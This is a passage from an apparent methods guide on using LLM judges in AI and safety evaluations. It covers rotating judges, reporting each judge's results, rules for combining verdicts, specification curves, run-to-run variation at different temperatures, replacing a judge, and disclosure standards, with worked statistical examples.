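Using several judges need not require more verdicts. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates judges through a shuffled list of prompts, so that each response gets one verdict and each judge scores an equal share. In the worked example, rotating three judges through 100 prompts would give a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for one judge giving the same number of verdicts. The rotation should be the same for every system, so that the same judge, strict or lenient, scores every system's answer to a given prompt.

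Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that served as both targets and judges. They ranked the models on MT-Bench with five verdicts per prompt and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of resamples with one judge, 27% when all five judges scored one response, and 20% when the judges rotated over five responses. With 50 verdicts per prompt, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotating judges but stayed at about 50% for a single judge.

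The comparison counts verdicts but not the work of generating responses. Rotation used five responses per prompt and the full panel used one, a difference that would add a lot of computation in a test made of long conversations. The comparison also treats the full panel's average as correct, so rotation reproduces any bias that the whole panel shares. Because no two judges score the same response, rotation makes it harder to see why they disagree. A sensible compromise is to have every judge score a pilot sample and then rotate them through the rest.

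### Mixed models

The calculations so far work best when every judge has scored every response. Mixed models estimate the same variances by regression and handle missing verdicts better. Messing fits one with standard software. A generalized mixed model also suits yes-or-no labels, because it models the log-odds of a harmful label instead of the rate.

The choice between analysing rates and log-odds can change the amount of system-by-judge variance. Suppose one judge labels 4% of one system's responses harmful and 20% of another's, and a stricter judge doubles the odds for both. The rates become 7.7% and 33.3%, so the gap grows from 16 percentage points to almost 26. An analysis of the rates would count part of that growth as the stricter judge disfavouring the second system, but on the log-odds scale the judge is equally strict with both. Switching between these scales cannot remove a ranking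 reversal, in which two judges put the systems in opposite orders.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a statistical model with a separate term for each combination of judge and system. The model estimates a judge's favouritism along with the difference between systems, with a range of uncertainty for both. The paper also shows how to model ordered scores, such as 1 to 10, without assuming that the steps are equal. Its examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large the effects are in practice.

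Researchers must still decide whether their judges are the only ones of interest or a sample of those that readers might use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the equivalent distinction for prompts in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general need different calculations. On three benchmarks without judges, generalized mixed models often gave narrower intervals for the broader measure of accuracy but required more assumptions.

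No statistical model can make up for having very few judges. The multiplier of 1.96 in the minimum detectable difference is correct only when researchers already know the variances well. A study that instead estimates its error from how much the gap between two systems varies across its own three judges needs a multiplier of 4.30. In the worked example, that raises the minimum detectable difference for three judges and 100 prompts from 0.44 to about 0.97.

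## Presenting scores and rankings judge by judge

Scores from three judges can show whether those judges agree about a particular result, but three are too few to show how much judges vary in general. Suppose a team compares a base model with a safety-trained version of it. Judges A, B and C label both models' responses to 500 harmful requests. They also choose the better of the two models' answers to each of 500 ordinary requests. The team balances the order of the answers, so a win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to helpfulness.

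| Judge | Base model's harmful-response rate (%) | Trained model's harmful-response rate (%) | Change in points (95% interval) | Trained model's win rate in % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | −6 (−8.8 to −3.2) | 52 (47.6 to 56.4) |
| B | 25 | 18 | −7 (−10.6 to −3.4) | 47 (42.6 to 51.4) |
| C | 8 | 9 | +1 (−1.3 to +3.3) | 44 (39.6 to 48.4) |
| Mean | 15 | 11 | −4 | 47.7 |
| Range | 8 to 25 | 6 to 18 | −7 to +1 | 44 to 52 |

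If the team published only the mean harm rates, readers would learn that training cut the rate from 15% to 11%, but not that the rate did not improve under judge C, or that two of the three judges preferred the base model's everyday answers more often than not.

Reporting ranges helps, but the range of the change is more useful than the range of each model's rate. The rates of 8% to 25% and 6% to 18% overlap so much that training seems to have had no clear effect, although there is one under both A and B. Much of the width of these ranges comes from B's strictness with both models, which cancels out when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's.

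Zhu and colleagues, who proposed rotating judges, published a table of this kind for five models that judged one another on MT-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score across the judges, 8.75 out of 10, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 8.72. But the Llama judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and the GPT judge ranked GPT-5.2 first. The Qwen judge ranked Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first, while the other four judges ranked it last.

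### The change and its interval

Because both models answer the same requests, the team should calculate the interval from paired labels. Let *b* be the number of requests on which a judge labels only the base model's response harmful, and *c* the number on which it labels only the trained model's response harmful. With *n* requests,

change = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

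For judge A, *b* is 42 and *c* is 12, so the change is −6 points and the interval extends 2.8 points either way. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples would increase that margin to 3.5 points. The other intervals in the table use assumed values of *b* = 60 and *c* = 25 for judge B, and *b* = 15 and *c* = 20 for judge C.

Judge C's interval includes zero, so its verdicts are not evidence that training made the model more harmful. But the choice of requests doesn't explain the difference between C's result and A's. The two judges' changes differ by 7 points, and the interval for that difference runs from 3.3 to 10.7 if their errors from the choice of requests are uncorrelated. Those errors are probably positively correlated because both judges read the same responses, which would make the interval narrower. Readers can't work out this interval exactly from the separate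 ones, so the team should publish it.

The mean falls by 4 points across the three judges. The interval for this change extends at most 2.9 points either way, however closely the judges' labels are correlated, so the fall is statistically significant for these judges. If the team instead treats them as a sample of the judges that readers might use, the changes of −6, −7 and +1 give an interval from about −15 to +7, which includes zero. A paper that prints an interval for the mean should state whether it applies only to the judges used or to a wider set of judges.

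### Why a high tau can miss the reversal that matters

With only two systems, tau between two judges is either 1 or −1. Suppose the team also tests six other systems, and judges A and C disagree only about the order of the base and trained models. They order 27 of the 28 pairs the same way, so tau is (27 − 1) / 28 = 0.93. The team could truthfully report that A and C agree almost completely on the ranking, even though they disagree about the paper's main claim.

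A paper should therefore print tau for each pair of judges and name the pairs of systems on which they disagree. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of systems that two judges rank in opposite orders is (1 − τ) / 2. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, gives tau for all six pairs of its four judges. The values range from 0.897 to 0.945, so judges disagree on about 3% to 5% of pairs of systems. One of the two lowest values is between two versions of Gemini, which the average of 0.913 would not show. The paper takes the high agreement as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but judges with the same biases would also agree.

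Tau also doesn't distinguish a judge that favours particular systems from one that makes scattered mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests that users had already voted on. Tau between a judge's ranking and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Han and Kim then simulated judges that disagreed with users as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range the simulation produced.

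Breaking the results down by developer showed that three of the judges favoured their own developer's systems more than users did, and that GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest tau, strongly favoured Anthropic's. Readers would see this pattern in a table of each judge's preference for each developer, but not in a list of taus.

Studies with several measures need a separate tau for each. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, changing the judge had little effect on the ranking by the main accuracy measure but more on the ranking by recall. The alternative judges scored an earlier set of 11 models, so the comparison tests the judges but doesn't rescore the models in the main results.

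### How often two systems reverse

A reversal share measures how unstable the order of two models is. To calculate it, the team draws 500 requests at random with replacement, keeping every judge's labels for both models' responses to each request. It then recalculates the rates and checks whether any two judges order the models differently. The team repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the reversal share is the percentage of repetitions in which judges disagree on the order. Zhang's reversal percentages come from the same procedure, but with twelve prompts for one judge model instead of several judges.

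In the constructed case, judge C gives the trained model the higher rate in about 78% of resamples, while A and B almost never do, so the reversal share is about 78%. Printing how often each judge favours the base model (about 0% for A, 0% for B and 78% for C) would be clearer, because it would show that the reversals all come from C.

The reversal share has two other weaknesses. It counts a reversal of a tenth of a point the same as one of ten points, and it can rise as judges are added, because each extra judge may order two nearly tied systems differently. If two systems were equally safe and the judges' errors were independent, three judges would disagree about the order 75% of the time.

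Resampling can also include repeated runs of a judge. When Ayyagari resampled both prompts and runs, two to seven of the nine gaps between systems adjacent in the ranking were too small to distinguish from zero, depending on the judge and benchmark. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of prompts. A leaderboard could show this uncertainty by marking such systems as tied.

Ayyagari also sorted the seven expected orderings that failed in at least one run by how they failed. In three cases the judges disagreed with one another, in two a judge's verdict changed between runs, and in two every judge contradicted the expectation. More reruns could settle an unstable verdict, but they wouldn't resolve a steady disagreement between judges, and when every judge contradicts an expectation, the expectation may be wrong. Averaging over judges would hide the differences between these cases.

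### Leaving out one judge at a time

To see whether one judge is responsible for the mean result, the team can recalculate it without each judge in turn.

| Judges included | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) | Change (points) | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15.0 | 11.0 | −4.0 | 47.7 |
| B and C | 16.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 | 45.5 |
| A and C | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 48.0 |
| A and B | 18.5 | 12.0 | −6.5 | 49.5 |

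The mean harmful-response rate falls whichever judge the team leaves out, so this check alone would not reveal that C disagrees. Each average either leaves out C's small rise or combines it with another judge's larger fall. The check works better when one judge produces the whole effect. For example, changes of −14, +1 and +1 also average −4, but the average becomes +1 without the first judge.

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report this check. It tests how five systems respond to indirect expressions of distress, scoring each reply against reference policies based on practitioners' annotations. Every reply was scored by three judges, none from the same model family as any of the systems. The paper reports each judge's rates with intervals, the agreement between each pair of judges, and the largest effect of removing a judge. Removing one changed the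 share of replies that fully met a policy by at most 2.13 points.

That number is only somewhat reassuring, because removing one of three judges can't move the mean by more than a third of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The largest gap was 7.8 points, so the largest possible change was 2.6. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.3 to 2.2 points apart, depending on the policy, so a change of about 2 points could affect their order. Tan and colleagues report that one judge, MiniMax M3, ranked DeepSeek above Grok under several policies. The rest of the ranking is more secure because the gaps between other systems are often much larger.

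Leaving out one judge at a time is more informative for the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 is 0.03 points with all five judges and grows to 0.16 without the GPT judge. The lead disappears if either the Llama judge or the Gemini judge is left out, and GPT-5.2 is very slightly ahead without the Claude judge. These calculations use rounded scores, but they still show that the panel doesn't establish which model is best.

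### Safety and helpfulness on one plot

If the team presents safety and helpfulness in separate tables, readers may not notice that no single judge's scores support both parts of a claim. A paper that used judge B for safety and judge A for helpfulness would report a 7-point fall in harmful responses and a 52% win rate, although neither judge's scores show both results.

A simple plot avoids this problem. The horizontal axis shows the change in the harmful-response rate, the vertical axis shows the trained model's win rate, and each judge has one point with an interval along each axis. Lines at zero change and at a 50% win rate divide the plot into quarters. Judge A's point falls in the quarter where the trained model is safer and more helpful, B's where it is safer but less helpful, and C's where it is more harmful and less helpful. A's interval for the win rate extends down to 47.6%, so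 even A's verdicts don't rule out a small loss of helpfulness.

Safety classifiers that can't compare answers for helpfulness wouldn't appear on the plot, so the team should list the harm rates measured with them beside it. The plot also needs a label or a second panel for over-refusal.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Sometimes a team needs a single number, for example to decide whether a model passes a release threshold. It can combine the judges' rates, or combine their verdicts on each response and then calculate a rate. In the constructed case, the results of combining verdicts also depend on which responses the judges flag in common, so those rows assume one plausible pattern of overlap.

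| Rule | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the judges' rates | 15.0 | 11.0 | −4.0 |
| Median of the judges' rates | 12.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Majority vote on each response | 12.4 | 8.4 | −4.0 |
| Harmful if any judge flags it | 28.6 | 21.0 | −7.6 |
| Harmful only if every judge flags it | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Highest rate for each model | 25.0 | 18.0 | −7.0 |
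| Judge with the least favourable change | 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |

"Worst judge" could mean either of the last two rows, which support opposite conclusions, so a team that adopts a worst-judge rule has to state which it means. Using the highest rate for each model gives a cautious estimate of how harmful the model is, but it makes training look very effective because B is the strictest judge of both models. Using the least favourable change gives a cautious estimate of the improvement.

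The 3-point fall in the median compares judge A's rate for the base model with judge C's rate for the trained model, so part of it comes from switching judges. Taking the median of the three judges' changes avoids this and gives a 6-point fall.

Rules that combine verdicts also have different error rates. Suppose each judge catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors:

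| Rule | True-positive rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Measured change for a true fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge | 99.2 | 27.1 | −3.6 |
| Majority | 89.6 | 2.8 | −4.3 |
| Every judge | 51.2 | 0.1 | −2.6 |

Judges' errors are usually correlated, so real panels would differ less from a single judge. Requiring every judge to agree will still remove false alarms, but it will also miss more harmful responses and can make a real improvement hard to detect.

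*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for defeating safeguards over several turns of conversation. When an attack counted as successful only if all three judges agreed that it was, instead of being scored by each method's own judge, attack success rates fell by 5 to 69 points and the methods' ranking changed. This strict rule is sensible for testing claims that an attack works. It is lenient when a developer claims that a model is safe, because a harmful response counts as safe if even one judge misses it.

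Han and Kim tested majority voting and measured agreement on which system won each pairing. Users' votes gave a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. A majority vote of the five judges found a clear winner in 21 of those pairs and matched the users in 20. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each matched the users in 22, while GPT-6 Luna found a clear winner in 14 and matched them in only 7. Majority voting therefore protected against picking a bad judge but didn't improve on the best ones. Three of the five judges were from Anthropic, so they could outvote the other two.

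Requiring two judges to agree helped only when one of them was poor. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one. Combining either of them with Luna gave a conclusion for only 8 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions matched the users'. A team without human labels would not know which case applied, so it should report how many comparisons were undecided as well as how many judges agreed.

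### Plotting every reasonable analysis

A specification curve extends the judge-by-judge table to other choices the team could reasonably have made. In the constructed case, three judges, two wordings of the judge prompt and two ways of treating unreadable verdicts would produce 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the result. The team calculates the change for each version and plots the changes with their intervals, sorted from most to least favourable. A grid below the plot shows which choices produced each point. If judge C's four versions were all at the unfavourable end, readers could see that the result depended much more on the judge than on the wording or the treatment of unreadable verdicts.

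*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used specification curves to study how software built around a model affects its safety scores. One design, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and sends them to the model separately. A curve of 18 specifications varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%.

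None of the 18 specifications changed the judge. Code scored about 81% of the responses against multiple-choice answers, so a different judge could not have affected most of the data. For the remaining responses, Gringras compared the main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with a keyword scorer from an earlier version of the paper. Their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.35), and by Gringras's count the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

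Those four findings changed to different degrees. With the main judge, an apparent fall of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6, a fall of 28.6 points disappeared, and a rate of information leakage dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. The judge's labels refined the fourth finding, a classification of the models' behaviour, but did not overturn it. Keyword matching is a weak way to detect refusals, but the comparison is fair because the paper's earlier results came from keyword matching. A result can therefore look very stable on a specification curve that leaves out the choice that matters most.

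A second curve in the same study covered 384 specifications, and 74.2% of them showed a significant improvement in safety from adding a second agent to criticise the model's answers. In the main analysis, the same design lowered the safety rate by 0.8 points. The curve is a good reason to distrust that small fall, but it does not mean that the design has a 74.2% chance of improving safety, because the specifications reuse the same data and the researcher decides how many of each kind to include. In the constructed case, testing ten prompt wordings with judge A and two with each of the others could raise the favourable share from 8 of 12 to 24 of 28 without adding any evidence about judge C's unfavourable results.

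*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) similarly varied the instructions for Arena-Hard's judge. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's saved answers to 500 prompts under eight setups. These combined two sets of criteria with two output formats, each with and without a description of the task as coding assistance. GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9 in the four setups where the judge reasoned before its verdict, and 49.4 to 49.9 in the four where it gave only a label. A score of 50 means the models are level, so the model that came out ahead changed with the output format, although the label-only scores are close to ties. Some of the label-only prompts also left out other instructions, so the format may not be the only cause.

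Yorke ran each setup at least twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing changes. Repeating the default setup moved the score by about one point but changed the verdict (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. In an earlier set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.18 points but changed the verdict on 38.3% of prompts. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so they matter little for comparing these two models, but they matter a lot to anyone using individual verdicts to flag responses for safety review. A results table should therefore show the share of changed verdicts beside the change in score, and give both figures for an unchanged rerun.

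Small changes in score can also move a model several places on a leaderboard. In three runs with the same setup, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Arena-Hard's documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with an adjustment for style, and offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative. But GPT-4.1 is the default in the version of the code that Yorke used, so a team that keeps the default won't be using the official judge.

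## Disclosing the judge's prompt, version and settings

As the Arena-Hard example shows, readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which model gave the verdicts. Another team needs the saved responses and the full judge configuration to repeat the judging. Reporting each item below prevents a particular failure.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dated model identifier, provider and calling software | The same name later points to a different model |
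| Access dates | Readers can't tell which state of a changing service gave the verdicts |
| Full judge prompt and rubric | Another team writes a prompt with the same meaning and gets a different rate |
| Temperature, token limit and reasoning settings | The provider's defaults apply without anyone noticing |
| Number of runs and how the team combined them | A verdict that changes from run to run looks settled |
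| Parser and fallback rule | The code turns formatting failures into verdicts |
| Judge refusals and unreadable verdicts for each system | Missing verdicts shift one system's rate more than the other's |
| Raw judge outputs | Nobody can recompute the result under a different rule |

All of this fits in a short box. The hypothetical example below is for judge A from the previous section, which labelled 12% of the base model's 500 responses harmful and 6% of the trained model's.

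| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Judge A, version dated 2026-09-14, called directly through its developer's API |
| Access dates | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text in an attached file; chosen from four drafts on 60 pilot responses before the main run |
| Settings | Temperature 0, reasoning off, limit of 1,000 output tokens, no seed option |
| Runs | One verdict per response; 100 responses judged five times, of which 3 changed label at least once |
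| Parser | Reads the "label" field and retries once if it is missing |
| Fallback | Counts a response as harmful if there is still no label |
| Judge refusals | Base model 2 of 500, trained model 1 of 500 |
| Unreadable after retry | Base model 1 of 500, trained model 5 of 500 |
| Raw outputs | All judge replies and labels public; responses labelled harmful available to researchers on request |

These entries let a reader check how much the fallback rule affects the results. It produced three of the base model's 60 harmful labels and six of the trained model's 30. Counting those nine responses as safe would give rates of 11.4% and 4.8%, an improvement of 6.6 points instead of 6, so the team's rule slightly weakens its own claim.

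### Repeating the same call

Temperature controls how readily a model picks a less likely next word. At 0 it should always pick the most likely word, so many teams assume that a judge at temperature 0 will repeat its verdicts exactly. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on responses near the pass mark flipped between pass and fail, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single response.

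Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline responses still received different verdicts, even when Tamba restricted the judge to the most likely word at every step. Seven borderline cases can't show how often ordinary verdicts flip. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

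Hosted services process many users' requests together on hardware the researcher doesn't control, which can slightly alter a model's calculations. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that at temperature 0 the remaining variation affects only the few items where the model gives two options almost equal probability. In safety evaluation, those are likely to be the responses where a policy is least clear.

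Some newer judges can't be set to temperature 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, and *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic marking, found that its GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. The study marked 23 students' work five times with each of several models. GPT-4.1, which allows temperature 0, gave 15 of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for three. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. If a judge has no temperature setting, a paper should say so and measure the variation with repeated runs. M-GATE marks its temperature-0 results for such models with an asterisk.

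These flips usually have little effect on an average. Suppose 25 of 500 responses are so borderline that each verdict is a coin toss. The standard deviation between runs would then be 0.5 points for one system's harmful-response rate and about 0.7 points for the difference between two such systems. This variation could explain a 1-point improvement but not a 6-point one. Flips also matter when a single failed item can block a release.

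*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows the same contrast between single scores and averages. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the correlation between the average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. However, the three intended levels were widely spaced, so the result doesn't show that a judge at temperature 1 can order two similar responses.

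### Why a description of the prompt is not enough

Zhang used twelve prompts to show that wording alone can move a harmful-response rate by 20 points, but tested only one judge model. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items, each with two instructions that differed only in wording. In one pair, for example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate", with the same two possible answers.

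Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each judge twice with each wording. The repeats measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when nothing changed, and subtracting its agreement across wordings from this rate gave the drop caused by rewording. If a judge gave the same verdict on 98% of items when nothing changed and on 90% across wordings, the drop would be 8 points. They did not interpret results from judges that repeated their own verdicts less than 90% of the time, because rewording can't reduce agreement much when a judge is already erratic.

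Rewording the judge's prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for a practically meaningful effect. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came from rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Judgments were more stable when the judge chose between two answers or gave a yes-or-no verdict. Larger models in the same family were not consistently more stable, so using a large judge doesn't justify leaving the prompt out of a paper.

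Their own mistakes are further reasons to publish everything. In a discarded pilot, one wrong sampling setting made a judge so inconsistent with itself that the effect of rewording the prompt disappeared, and nothing in the outputs revealed the mistake. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look more sensitive to wording than it was. Readers can find such an error if the prompt is published, but not if they are told only that "two equivalent prompts" were used.

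The software that calls the judge can also affect its judgments. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge agreed with itself much less often inside an agent tool than through a direct API call. Changing only the hosting provider seems to have less effect. When Anand ran the same model through two providers, the system-by-judge variance between the providers was 1.4% to 5.0% of the system-by-judge variance between different current models.

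### Missing verdicts

A judge can fail to give a verdict because it refuses, runs out of tokens or answers in a format that the parser can't read. Refusals are a particular problem in safety work because a judge may be most likely to refuse when a response is very harmful. If 40 of a system's 500 responses are harmful and the judge refuses to label 10 of those 40, dropping the 10 lowers the measured rate of harmful responses from 8% to about 6.1%, even if every other label is correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore record refusals separately from unreadable answers.

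A low token limit can remove a judge from a panel almost unnoticed. Some of Anand's reasoning judges returned empty replies because the limit allowed enough tokens for a score but not for the reasoning before it. In the test of MT-Bench's own template, one judge failed so often that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 prompts. Readers know that the final panel differed from the planned one only because Anand reported it.

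Yang, Hou and Yang show how a fallback rule can make a result hard to interpret. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points when it debated with a stronger model. But when the code couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the raw replies or count the failures. Some of the improvement may have come from the judges producing readable verdicts in later rounds, and nobody can tell how much without rerunning the experiment. Yang, Hou and Yang acknowledge this and recommend that other teams store raw outputs, parser status and every intermediate verdict.

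### When the judge is replaced

Even with a complete record, a team can't rerun a judge that its provider has withdrawn. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark student essays and lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through. A hosted model may also change while its name stays the same. *MemStrata* (2026), which tests a memory system for language models, reused an old grade only if the answer, reference, full prompt and recorded judge configuration all matched exactly. It warns that even then, a matching model name doesn't guarantee that the provider is still running the same weights. A team can avoid both problems by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

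A model's newest release is not reliably a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on three sets of pairwise judgments. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the nine comparisons between consecutive releases, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. The newest release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four.

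A larger judge clearly helped only at the bottom of the range tested. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to 61.7% with the 4-billion one. Further increases in size brought smaller gains or none, and on one dataset the 32-billion judge was a percentage point less accurate than the smallest. These tests could have missed small improvements, but they are a good reason not to assume that upgrading the judge makes old and new scores comparable.

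Two versions of a judge model can correlate about equally well with human scores, the usual measure of quality, and still give very different scores. In Sunkavalli's study, the correlation was 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, yet the newer version scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points, three down and two up. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken a drop in scores for a fall in standards.

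To bridge a change of judge, a team scores the same saved responses with both judges. In this constructed example, it tested an earlier system with the old judge and wants to compare it with a successor:

| System | Harmful-response rate, old judge (%) | Harmful-response rate, new judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 8 | 12 |
| Successor | 4 | 7 |

If the team compared the earlier system's published 8% with the successor's 7% under the new judge, it would report an improvement of only 1 point. The improvement is 4 points when the old judge scores both systems and 5 points when the new judge does. If the old judge is no longer available, the team can still fill in the right-hand column, as long as it saved the earlier system's responses.

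The bridge has to cover every system in the comparison. The new judge raised the earlier system's rate by 4 points but the successor's by only 3. Subtracting 4 points from the successor's new score would give 3%, but the old judge gave it 4%. Because of this differential error, a single correction for the stricter judge would not work for both systems.

Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the five changes except the smallest, which needed about 100 essays. Harm labels need larger samples because a yes-or-no label contains less information than a 1,000-point score. If a new judge changes 4% of labels, all from safe to harmful, 20 responses would contain fewer than one changed label on average. A team would need about 200 responses from each system for an 80% chance of finding the change statistically significant.

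*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) changed judges during the study, grading sixteen models with Claude Opus 4.6 and four others with Opus 4.8. The prompt, rules and parser stayed the same. The paper discloses the change clearly and gives the model identifier and token limit for Opus 4.6. It also had independent judges regrade 100 answers, and concludes from their 89% to 94% agreement that the change of version did not affect the grades. That conclusion is too strong, because disagreement on 6% to 11% of answers leaves room for a shift of several points in the four models' scores. Grading the same answers with both Opus versions would have tested the effect of the change directly. The judges' settings probably differed too, since the paper gives a temperature of 0 for Opus 4.6 and, according to Tamba, Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting.

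### How much researchers disclose

Most papers name their judge but leave out other details needed to repeat the judging. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 of the 628 results, and identified 227 that compared systems using a judge.

| Disclosed in the paper | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2 |
| Number of test items | 70.0 |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8 |
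| Judge version | 38.8 |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8 |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9 |

A language model coded the papers, and a person checked 30 of them. The person found repeated runs reported in 16.7% of the 30, close to the model's 20.0%. The version figure is much less certain, because the person accepted looser descriptions as a version and counted 73% of the 30 papers, compared with the model's 53%. The text of Anand's paper also bases the reporting rates on 227 papers, while the table's caption gives 92. The safest conclusion is that naming the judge is normal and reporting repeated runs is rare.

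These omissions affect a growing share of research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers used judge models before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used them, 37.4% compared the judge with human ratings. Both items on judge models in the paper's checklist concern human raters, so a study could satisfy them without publishing the judge's prompt or version.

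Developers seem to disclose less than independent testers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 100,000 published results for basic settings such as temperature and token limit. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside group had reported, the outside groups disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers disclosed none.

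This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the settings describe how testers ran the target system. Some developers may have published settings in documents that the database does not include. But if developers often omit the temperature of the model they are selling, they probably don't document the judge's temperature more carefully.

Full disclosure is possible in safety research. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), for example, discloses its complete definition of safety, its judge versions and its prompt templates.

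### Documentation standards

*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), is the standard closest to the list at the start of this section. Its 45 questions cover the judge's version, access date and settings, the prompt's structure, and whether the code is public. They also cover which models and prompts the team tried before choosing, which would show readers whether the team had many chances to find a favourable judge. But none covers how many verdicts were missing or how the code handled them.

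*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a shorter form of 27 questions for any kind of AI evaluation. Its guidance for judge models is to report the model, prompting strategy, temperature and agreement with other judges or people. The form is not much help if it accepts incomplete answers, yet the paper's own completed example for MT-Bench identifies the judge only as "GPT-4", with no version, prompt or temperature.

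Evaluation Cards gathers information that is already public and flags what is missing, rather than adding another form. This makes it easier to adopt, but its reproducibility check for an ordinary benchmark requires only a temperature and a token limit, so a result could pass without a published judge prompt.

Government guidance is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, and invited comments until March 31. In July, nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* still linked to the January draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

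Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every system they compare. If they revise the protocol, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. These rules are sensible for any study that uses a judge. However, the guidance is mainly about capabilities and excludes refusal testing, attempts to defeat safeguards, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover most safety comparisons that depend on a judge.

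For now, a safety team could answer the LLJ Cards questions about the judge and add the full prompt, the number of runs, and the refusals and unreadable verdicts for each system.

### The case for keeping a prompt private

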